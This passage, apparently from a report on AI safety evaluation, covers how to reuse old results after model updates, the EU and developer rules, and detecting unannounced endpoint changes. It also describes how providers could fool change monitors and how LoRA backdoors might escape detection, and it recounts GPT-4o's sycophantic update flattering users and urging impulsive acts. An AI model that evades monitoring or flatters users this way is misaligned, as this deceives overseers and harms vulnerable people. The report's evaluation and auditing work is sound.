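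A test can find no difference because nothing has changed or because it had too few runs to detect the change. With a 1% baseline and 200 new runs, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least 6 violations to detect an increase. Suppose the update has tripled the true rate to 3%. The expected count is then 6, but the new version will produce 5 or fewer about 44% of the time. When that happens, the evaluator pools the new runs with the 4,000 earlier ones and reports at most 45 violations in 4,200 runs, a rate of 1.07% or less. If the rate has only doubled, to 2%, the test misses the change 79% of the time.

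Test-then-pool also gives evaluators an incentive to test less. With 50 new runs, it takes 3 violations for the evaluator to drop the old results, so a true rate of 3% goes undetected 81% of the time. A single run can also change the estimate sharply. Five violations in 200 new runs give a pooled estimate of 1.07%, but with six, the evaluator drops the old results and reports 3%.

She can make the test more sensitive by dropping the old results if she sees 4 or more violations. The test then misses a true rate of 3% only 15% of the time. She will also discard good data in 14% of cases where nothing has changed, but then she only has to do some extra runs. For a safety check, this is usually a better trade-off than the conventional 5% false-alarm rate.

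### Proving that little has changed

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest change she would accept. The test assumes that the change is at least that large, and she keeps the old results only if the new data make this implausible. A full equivalence test rules out both a large rise and a large fall in unsafe behaviour. A non-inferiority test is the one-sided version that checks only for a large rise, which is what safety evaluators mostly worry about.

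The next table shows how many new runs are needed for a test with a 5% chance of passing a system exactly at the limit and an 80% chance of passing one that hasn't changed.

| Old rate | Limit for the new rate | New runs needed | Most violations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | about 300 | 4 |
| 1% | 2% | about 970 | 12 |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 3,200 | 36 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 9,700 | 12 |

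These figures assume the old rate is known exactly. If the evaluator estimated it from 4,000 runs, the requirement in the third row roughly doubles.

With only 200 new runs, she could rule out a rate of 3% if she saw at most one violation. A system with a true rate of 3% would pass less than 2% of the time, compared with 44% under test-then-pool. But an unchanged system would pass only 40% of the time, so she would often have to collect more data even though the system had not changed.

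For rare violations, showing that the rate is stable can take almost as many runs as starting again. An evaluator who has collected 3,200 new runs to show that the rate is still below 1.5% hardly needs the 4,000 old ones. The method saves runs mainly where a wide margin is acceptable, which depends on how much harm a violation does. The evaluator also has to choose the margin before she sees the results, because otherwise she can always find one that the new version meets.

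### Counting old runs at a discount

The power prior, which the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced in 2000, keeps old data but reduces their influence. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates*, a simulation study of a cancer trial, gives the general definition. For a violation rate θ it is

π(θ | old data, α) ∝ L(θ | old data)^α × π₀(θ)

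Here L is the likelihood, which measures how well each possible rate explains the old results, and π₀ describes what the evaluator believed before she had any results. The weight α runs from 0, which discards the old data, to 1, which pools them fully.

For 40 violations in 4,000 runs, the likelihood is proportional to θ⁴⁰(1 − θ)³⁹⁶⁰. Raising this to the power 0.1 gives θ⁴(1 − θ)³⁹⁶, which is what 4 violations in 400 runs would give. The weight therefore multiplies both the old violations and the old runs. If π₀ has little influence, the estimate is

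estimate = (new violations + α × old violations) / (new runs + α × old runs)

Now suppose the new version produces 12 violations in 200 runs. Counting the old results at full weight gives an estimate of 52 / 4,200, or 1.24%. Counting them at one-tenth weight gives 16 / 600, or 2.7%, and ignoring them gives 6%. The one-tenth figure matches the earlier partial-pooling estimate for 12 violations in 200 runs because the other contexts had almost the same weight in that estimate as the old version has in this one.

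The answer therefore depends on the weight α, and the evaluator needs a basis for choosing it. If she investigates any system whose estimated rate is above 5%, she will investigate this one only if α is below 1/80. With even a seemingly cautious weight of one-tenth, the 4,000 earlier runs count as 400, which is twice the number of new runs.

Some methods use the data to set the weight given to earlier results. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* bases it on the probability that the old and new data are equivalent. A simplified version for the safety check could define equivalence as a new rate within half a percentage point of the old 1%, and treat all rates as equally likely beforehand. The weight is then 0.50 after 2 violations in 200 runs, 0.08 after 5, 0.03 after 6 and practically zero after 12. Even an exact match gets only half weight,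 because 200 runs are too few to show that the rates are close.

| New violations in 200 runs | New runs only | Full pooling | Test-then-pool | One-tenth weight | Weight from equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 12 | 6.0% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 6.0% |

The data-driven weight works well at both ends of the table. It drops the old results when the new ones plainly contradict them, and unlike test-then-pool, it doesn't jump between 5 and 6 violations. In the middle of the table, it still pulls the estimate down. A version with a true rate of 3% will quite often produce 5 violations, and the evaluator would then report 1.6%.

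Knowing what the update changed also helps in deciding how much weight to give earlier results, which can vary by context. If the developer has retrained the model, the old results should count for little in any context until new data support them. If it has only added a filter for coding requests, the old results on medical questions may still count nearly in full, subject to a small check that the filter doesn't catch medical questions too.

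### What medical researchers ask of old data

Clinical researchers have argued about this problem since at least the 1970s. A trial compares patients who get a new treatment with controls who don't, and researchers can recruit fewer controls if they reuse those from earlier trials, known as historical controls. In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock listed conditions for doing so. The earlier controls should have had the same treatment as the current ones, in a recent study with the same entry requirements and the same way of measuring results. They should resemble the current patients, and largely the same investigators should have run both studies. There should also be no other reason to expect different results.

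Most of Pocock's conditions apply directly to AI evaluations. Old safety results are easier to reuse if the prompts, grader, settings and mix of contexts are the same, and if the same team ran both checks. But an update breaks two of the conditions, because the "treatment" is no longer the same and the update is itself a reason to expect different results. An AI evaluator who reuses old results therefore makes a stronger assumption than a researcher who reuses data from earlier patients on an unchanged drug.

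Medical devices are a closer parallel because manufacturers revise them much as AI companies revise models. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*, a tutorial review, warns that results can vary substantially between generations of a device, and also with physicians' training and the patients they treat. It says the key difficulty in borrowing from earlier studies is judging their similarity.

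Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, found that researchers often use historical data without thoroughly checking where it came from. They drew on Pocock's conditions and their own experience to write a set of questions to ask before using such data. An evaluator could do the same with little effort by recording the system prompt, reasoning setting, grader and access route with every result. Without that record, nobody can later tell whether an old result is comparable.

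Kert Viele and colleagues compared several ways of borrowing historical data in *Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials* (2014), including test-then-pool and power priors. When the old and current control groups were alike, borrowing could both increase power and reduce false positives. When they differed, it could bias estimates and either increase false positives or reduce power. Methods that weight the old data by how well it agrees with the current data limited the damage from large differences, but moderate differences remained a problem because they are hard to detect in a small trial.

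### Why old results don't improve the alarm

Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, showed that borrowing external data typically brings no gain in power if the limit on false alarms has to hold strictly. Old results may therefore not help an evaluator detect a bad update, even though more data usually mean more power.

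In the safety check, the old results are fixed at 40 violations in 4,000 runs, so only k, the number of violations in the 200 new runs, can vary. Any sensible rule for combining the two sets of results therefore amounts to a threshold on k. At one-tenth weight, the combined estimate is (k + 4) / 600. If the evaluator sets the alarm at 1.6%, it triggers when k reaches 6, exactly as it would without the old data. Setting it at 1.5% lowers the threshold to 5 violations, which pushes the false alarm rate slightly above the 5% limit. Setting it at 2%, which might look reasonable for a baseline of 1%, raises the threshold to 8 violations, and a true rate of 3% then goes undetected about 75% of the time instead of 44%. Letting the weight depend on the data doesn't help, because the weight would also depend only on k.

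Viele and colleagues found gains in power, but only by letting the false-positive rate rise when the old and new groups differ. Some researchers openly accept that trade-off. *Bayesian methods*, a paper on sepsis trials, describes a plan to use an earlier trial's results to increase the power of a new one, and states that the chance of a false positive will exceed 5%. Tightening the threshold to get back to 5% would cancel the gain in power. The paper notes that US guidance on medical devices permits looser control of false positives when researchers use prior information.

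That precedent suits safety checks poorly. The earlier data in the sepsis trial support the treatment, so borrowing from them makes researchers quicker to announce an effect. Borrowing from a good safety record makes an evaluator slower to raise an alarm, because the record supports the view that nothing has changed. She would raise fewer false alarms but miss more changes.

The evaluator should use old results to establish the baseline of 1%, but leave them out of the test for whether the update changed the model's behaviour. Once new data have shown that the change is small, she can add the old results back to make her estimate more precise. If she wants a better chance of catching a bad update, she has to collect more new runs or tolerate more false alarms.

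### What the EU Code requires after an update

The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can choose to meet these duties by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter deals with "systemic" risks, chiefly help with weapons of mass destruction or large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. The chapter might not cover a rise in a model's rate of bad medical advice from 1% to 3%.

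A company that signs must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It must do so again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power per answer, new uses, a serious incident, and developments that make earlier tests a poor guide to behaviour outside the test. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market.

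A company also needn't repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". It must normally update its report on its most capable models at least every six months. It is exempt if the model's capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies) and affordances (such as the tools it can use) haven't changed, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already assessed.

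The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* includes the criteria for "similarly safe or safer". The newer model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of dangerous and general capabilities, within "a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor increases that don't materially add to the risk. It must also know of no difference that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and must leave a safety margin for measurement error. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and protects the other two similarly, it has very little left to do for them.

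The benchmark criterion works like an equivalence test, but it doesn't specify a margin or sample size. The criterion about known differences is closer to test-then-pool, since a company that runs few tests will know of few differences. The benchmarks also measure a model's capabilities rather than its behaviour, which is what a violation rate measures.

Between full assessments, companies must run lighter checks at trigger points they define themselves, such as after a set time or at a stage of development. These checks are exempt from the Code's standards of scientific rigour, which might require large enough samples and adequate statistical power. A lighter check could therefore be a 200-run test that misses a tripled violation rate 44% of the time. Yet the results of these checks affect whether a company does another full assessment.

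Material changes to prompts, filters or routing can trigger a new assessment, even though they aren't among the Code's example triggers. The European Commission's glossary treats versions with different tools or safety mitigations as versions of the same model, and the Code lists filters among those mitigations. Companies must also include the system prompt in their reports. Removing a filter that blocks weapons requests would almost certainly require a new assessment. The extra filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July probably wouldn't, because it didn't weaken the safety case, even though the model's software score fell. The rules are meant to catch increases in risk, so they don't guarantee that a published score still describes the product.

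### What the developers' own frameworks add

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet EU and Californian law, follows the Code closely but is looser in two places. At the six-month review, OpenAI doesn't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, whereas the Code also requires unchanged propensities and affordances. Under OpenAI's wording, a model that can do nothing new but breaks its rules more often could keep its old report, unless the increase is serious enough to undermine the original case for accepting the risk. OpenAI also writes that it "may" run lighter checks when it releases an updated model, but the Code makes them a commitment. Like the Code, OpenAI's list of examples doesn't mention prompts, filters or routing, though it covers changes in how a model fits into the company's systems if they materially increase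 risk.

OpenAI's second set of rules, its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, ties stronger safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. The existing thresholds were still in use on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra met the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had earlier judged only that Astra might reach that level, but changed its assessment after additional evaluations.

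Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, relies on Risk Reports that cover all the company's deployed models as they stand at publication, with "off-cycle updates" on the risks of individual models. In its industry-wide recommendations, the policy suggests that a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models, so that not every release needs a new one. This is pooling across versions, and it is reasonable if the argument rests on something all the models share, such as the lack of a dangerous ability. The case for pooling is much weaker for behaviour such as refusals, which changed markedly between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in RefusalBench.

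Anthropic is more specific about its filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It promises to keep them at least as robust as its initial ones, called Constitutional Classifiers, while reserving the right to change the details. A non-inferiority test could check this promise after each change to the filters, but Anthropic doesn't specify a margin or a sample size.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* focuses on severe risks from "high-impact capabilities". According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of version 3, the company assesses a model at its first external release and again after a meaningful jump in capability, with frequent early-warning tests in between. Version 3.1, which Google DeepMind (2025) dates to April 17, 2026 in a later addition to its announcement, added more capability levels for the company to track.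 A trigger based on capability will catch an update that makes a model much better at designing pathogens, but it could easily miss one that triples how often the model gives harmful help without changing its abilities.

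## Detecting unannounced changes behind an unchanged model name

Rules about what to do after an update only help if somebody knows the update happened. A developer has its own records, but a customer, researcher or regulator usually has only the API. They can test whether today's responses come from the same distribution as earlier ones, meaning that the system still gives each possible response with the same probability.

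*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this problem from model substitution, in which a provider sells one model and serves another. Its example is an endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a model) labelled gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The provider may sincerely regard the endpoint as unchanged even though its configuration has changed since evaluators tested it.

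Outsiders testing for a change have to compare samples of responses and allow for random variation between runs, because the same model can answer the same request differently. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines and compared them with commercial services running the same models. Across 100 requests, the outputs never matched exactly, even though the software was set to pick the likeliest token at every step.

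### Repeating a benchmark

The obvious method is to run the same benchmark regularly and watch the score, but this is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

Benchmark scores also respond weakly to some common changes. Cai and colleagues compared full-precision models with quantized copies. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% when quantized. An auditor would need about 250,000 answers from each version to detect a gap that small with 80% power, or somewhat fewer if both answered the same questions. On GPQA Diamond, the quantized copy scored higher, at 33.2% against 29.6%. The loss was easier to see in the smaller Llama 3 8B, which fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a set of mathematics problems.

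Many outside benchmarks also make the model choose its most likely token at each step. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out that this checks only the top choice, while users often get randomly sampled answers. If an update raised a model's probability of complying with a dangerous request from 12% to 40%, such a benchmark would still record only refusals.

### Comparing samples of whole answers

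Gao and colleagues proposed comparing the answers themselves, without marking them right or wrong. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from a reference system, P, and from the endpoint under test, Q. The reference can be the published weights of an open model or the same endpoint at an earlier date. A similarity function k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and the test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy:

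MMD = (average k within P) + (average k within Q) − 2 × (average k between P and Q)

If two answers from the old system agree at 12 positions on average, and two from the new system do too, but an old answer and a new one agree at only 9, the discrepancy is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If nothing has changed, all three averages are about 12 and the discrepancy is close to zero. Shuffling the answers between the two groups shows how large the discrepancy gets by chance.

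In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text to mark it as AI-generated. The test could also detect extra training on computer code, even though the prompts had nothing to do with code. This suggests that retraining on one subject leaves traces in answers about others.

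In the summer of 2024 they applied the test to 31 endpoints at which nine companies served Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's released weights, whereas chance alone would flag one or two of the 31 at the 5% significance level used in the simulations. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a completely different language model would have been. The test compared endpoints only with the published weights, so it doesn't show that any of them had changed over time, and all 11 could have differed from the day they opened.

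Cai and colleagues had less success with the same method. On smaller models with 8-bit quantization, its power stayed below 20%. It did better on larger models, but a provider could defeat it by mixing answers from the original model and the quantized copy. When only 20% of the answers came from the quantized copy, the test detected the difference about as often as it gives false alarms. Gao and colleagues had reported good average power against 8-bit quantization across five models, so part of the disagreement may come from the choice of models.

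### Tracking log probabilities

A sampled answer shows only the tokens the model produced. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20. A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a token, so a 50% chance becomes −0.69 and a 1% chance becomes −4.6.

Chauvin and colleagues built their test on these numbers. They send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the candidates for that token. They do this several times in each of two periods. If a candidate is missing from one response's list, they fill in the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher. They then average each candidate's log probability in each period and calculate

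S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ(old) − āᵢ(new)|

where n is the number of different candidates and āᵢ is the average for candidate i.

Suppose three candidates averaged −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 last week and −0.55, −1.10 and −3.30 this week. The differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, so S is 0.15. A permutation test, which evaluators also use to compare two model versions, shows whether that is unusual. If 4 of 1,000 random splits of the pooled responses give an S of 0.15 or more, the p-value is 0.004.

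In this example the leading candidate's probability fell from about 61% to 58%. An auditor who could only count sampled tokens would need more than 4,000 responses from each week to detect that fall with 80% power. An auditor with access to log probabilities can detect it with far fewer responses, because each one includes the probability itself, with only a little noise from the servers.

A single letter can reveal a change in how a model handles, say, medical questions because training and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts its response to almost any input. Longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, scored at best only about one percentage point higher than the single letter.

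To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues created a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered copies of a model by training it on between 1 and 512 ordinary conversations, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five small open-weight models, making 290 altered copies in total. The detection score in the next table is the probability that the test statistic is higher when comparing a model with an altered copy than when comparing it with itself. Guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for checking one endpoint hourly for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

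| Method | Detection score | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the top two scores overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate overall than the algebra questions. Its clear advantage is that it costs less than a two-thousandth as much. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of training that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. In one model, a single step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary training did.

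### What hourly monitoring found

At that price, Chauvin and colleagues could monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025, a combined 42.8 years of observation. Testing every hour at the 5% level would have produced roughly 19,000 false alarms even if no endpoint had ever changed. They therefore used a much stricter rule. They compared each 24-hour window with the one before it and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

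This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so the number of separate events is probably slightly lower. Random noise is unlikely to explain many of the rest, because the rule was strict. But the rule must also have missed changes, including any gradual ones, since neighbouring days would look almost alike. The detection scores from TinyChange don't show how many it missed, because they come from a different procedure on much smaller models.

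Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. Neither xAI nor Fireworks AI replied. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed a particular change, so the 37 changes remain suspected.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because the published weights never change. A company that hosts someone else's open model still chooses the software, precision and hardware, and users can't tell from the published weights when it changes them. Part of the imbalance reflects which endpoints were in the sample, but the rate of suspected changes also differed between providers. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had 3 in 11.3 years of observation, or about 0.3 a year per endpoint, while the seven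 other providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or about 1.1. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

Many APIs don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone, using "border inputs", prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable.

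If the first candidate's score is higher than the second's by d, and no other candidate comes close, the probability of the first at temperature T is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

With an exact tie, d is 0 and each candidate appears half the time. If an update raises d to 0.01, the first candidate's probability at a temperature of 1 becomes 50.25%, a change that is practically impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes 99.995%, so a prompt that used to give two different answers now nearly always gives the same one. For an ordinary prompt with a gap of 2, the same update changes nothing visible at low temperature, because the first candidate is chosen almost every time both before and after. Chauvin and colleagues proved more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, sensitivity to a small change in the weights falls to zero for an ordinary prompt but grows without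 limit for almost any change when there is a tie.

Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding and server noise make near-ties behave like them. To find these prompts, called border inputs, the auditor sends many very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that don't always get the same answer. She records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check needs three answers per input, or 15 requests in total. On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this method achieved a detection score of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. Model equality testing did much better than in the earlier comparison once it also ran at temperature zero, but it cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

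Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They counted a change only if the new pattern held for at least four days, so they excluded shorter episodes. One of the eight has a documented cause. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model, and recorded this in its public changelog. Anyone who hadn't read the changelog could have kept sending requests to the old name without knowing that a new model was answering.

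Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 a year per endpoint, nearly three times the overall rate in the hourly study. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the later study favoured cheap endpoints and used a different rule.

### Fingerprints of the same model at different providers

Border inputs have to be found separately for each model, and a change can destroy them. Leshin and colleagues avoid this by using one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint. Their system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests every few hours and converts each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. The resulting set of vectors is called a fingerprint. For each prompt, the system calculates the energy distance between the old vectors X and the new ones Y:

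energy distance = 2 × (average distance between X and Y) − (average distance within X) − (average distance within Y)

It adds these up over all prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value. It combines successive p-values into a running score of evidence that remains valid however often anyone checks it. When the score crosses a threshold, the system reports a change and adopts the latest fingerprint as its new baseline.

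Leshin and colleagues tested this on models they hosted themselves. Switching to another model family, a newer version, different serving software or a quantized copy triggered an alarm at the next hourly fingerprint. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect, so a small change can go undetected for most of a day, even with 800 requests an hour.

In November 2025, several companies' endpoints for the same open model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, were monitored for changes. The endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, showed none, while DeepInfra's triggered an alarm at nearly every fingerprint. Constant routing between dissimilar machines is a more likely cause than a new model every few hours. A published safety score for "Kimi-K2" could therefore describe one provider's endpoint consistently but another's only on average.

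### Shifts in judgements and political answers

Most of these tests measure whether responses have changed, but not what the change means to a reader. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, measured opinions instead. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, he asked five chatbot configurations to score the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents and 15 possible reforms. He used the consumer apps and kept the wording the same, but the order of the items changed daily. The judgements were mostly stable, but he found three changes in the underlying services.

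Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five days between September 15 and 21. On those days, at its highest effort setting, it scored 14.3% of presidential actions as having no net effect, compared with 2.5% on the other days before September 22. The change ended on September 22, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev kept using Opus 5. The cause is unknown, and Anthropic's published system prompt for the model shows no revision during this period. Vasilyev chose the five days after seeing the data, which makes the difference look stronger than it is. But when he compared all the days before the release with all the days after it, 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly.

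On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later date for the end of its training data, wrote longer comments, and expected less benefit from the reforms. Vasilyev suspects that a different model or configuration was answering under the same name.

Mistral's chatbot changed permanently when the tester's account moved to a new interface. Mistral announced the interface in its release notes but did not say which model it used. The average size of the chatbot's scores for presidential actions, ignoring sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50. Pooling the whole month's scores gives an average of 2.83, which is not accurate for either the old system or the new one.

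A longer study is weaker evidence of silent change. In *Changing Tunes*, a workshop paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Nogueira and colleagues put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed generally neutral but moved slightly to the right and became more hedged. Nogueira and colleagues don't say in the abstract that they held the model identifiers fixed, and they report that the shifts often coincided with new version releases, so at least some of the movement probably reflects differences between announced versions. The study shows that users who ask "ChatGPT" or "Claude" without specifying a version may get different political answers over time, but it can't show how often behaviour changes while the version stays the same.

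### From a changed distribution to changed safety

An alarm from one of these tests means that the distribution of responses to some prompts has changed, which does not necessarily mean that the system has become less safe. The more sensitive the test, the weaker the evidence an alarm provides about safety. For example, log-probability tracking can detect the effect of training a model on a single ordinary conversation, which in most cases would hardly affect its violation rate.

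Several alarms had causes that were probably harmless. One of the 37 suspected changes altered how tokens appeared as text but not their probabilities, which Chauvin and colleagues put down to a superficial change in the tokenizer. When Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Cai and colleagues found that changing the serving software or the type of processor shifted the same model's log probabilities. They also warn that such software differences can make model equality testing flag an honest provider. These changes could still affect safety, for example if a new software stack contains a bug. Neither Chauvin's two studies nor Leshin's measured violation rates before and after an alarm.

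The opposite error, missing a real change in behaviour, is more dangerous. Suppose a provider removes a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents. The weights are the same and the letter "x" never triggered the filter, so the log probabilities for "x" don't change, however often a tester sends it. A fixed set of 800 requests would also miss the change if none of them is about chemical weapons. RefusalBench found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 protein-design requests that Opus 4.6 had answered. If a filter caused those refusals, any test without questions about proteins would miss a similar change made under a constant model name.

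Retraining is easier to notice because it tends to change unrelated answers as well. Small shifts in those answers might therefore reveal a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a secret trigger appears. But a routine update would set off the same alarm, and a backdoor added with LoRA might not set it off.

A provider that wants to hide a change can also recognise the auditor's prompts and send them to the original model, or substitute the cheaper model for only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues argue that such tricks risk creating inconsistencies that others could discover, which would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That risk may deter an established company, but it does not technically prevent the provider from hiding a change.

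Limited access also restricts the tests. Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, but only 164 returned log probabilities. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock among the providers that offered none. Access can also change without warning, as it did on September 24, 2025, when OpenAI blocked one-token requests made through OpenRouter to its GPT-4.1 models by requiring at least 16 tokens of output. Border inputs work more widely, and searches found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints. The method failed on two Amazon endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

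Secure hardware could provide stronger evidence, since a processor can certify which weights and software it is running. In a test by Cai and colleagues, using secure hardware reduced the number of tokens processed per second by about 3% under heavy load and 15% with a single user. This method depends on the provider's cooperation, though, and a certificate for the model wouldn't cover a filter running on another machine.

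These tests are most useful for deciding when to repeat a safety check. Repeating the 4,000-run check from the earlier examples every month would take 48,000 runs a year. Repeating it only after an alarm would take about 3,400, at the hourly study's average rate of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. The evaluator could use some of the runs saved for a few scheduled checks, to catch changes that affect only dangerous requests and trigger no alarm.

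After an alarm, she should treat the old results as she would after an announced update. If no alarm has sounded, she can be somewhat more confident that the whole model hasn't changed since the old results, but no more confident about a filter that the monitoring prompts never reach. For an endpoint like DeepInfra's, which triggered alarms almost constantly, repeating the check after every alarm would be pointless. She would do better to spread the 4,000 runs over several weeks and report the range of daily results along with the average.

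## Changes that developers' own checks missed

Developers know about their own updates without outside tests, and they can try each one on staff first. Even so, in 2025 and 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all released changes that made a product worse, and later published explanations of what went wrong.

Pooling can cause a check to miss a bad change, because an average can dilute a problem that affects few requests. But there are other possible causes. The checks may not measure the behaviour at all, the build that staff test may differ from the one the public gets, or someone may spot the problem before release and be overruled. Splitting results by context doesn't address these other causes.

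### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users under the old name. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered and agreed with people even when this didn't help them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and acknowledges a safety concern for users' mental health. The company had expected the change to be subtle, so its release notes gave little detail.

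OpenAI's release process didn't include a test for sycophancy, although the company's own guidelines for its models discouraged it. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

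OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those with the new version liked it and were more likely to come back daily. However, OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, and it judged the new version partly by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would therefore do well in both training and the test.

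Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also thought the new version was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers' doubts.

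Pooling didn't cause OpenAI to miss the change, because it had no sycophancy scores to average. Splitting the thumbs-up ratings by topic probably wouldn't have helped either, since people probably enjoy flattery on many topics. Even with a better test, though, averaging over all users could have hidden the worst harm. After GPT-5 came out in August, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test that gave the new version to 10,000 people would include about seven such users.

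By Sunday, April 27, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version on Monday. But the previous version, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. If an evaluator compares each release only with the one before it, a series of small changes in the same direction can pass every time. The evaluator can guard against this by also comparing each release with a fixed older version.

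Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that nearly 50 people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Nobody can attribute these cases to the April update alone, because OpenAI withdrew it in less than a week and the conversations stretched over months.

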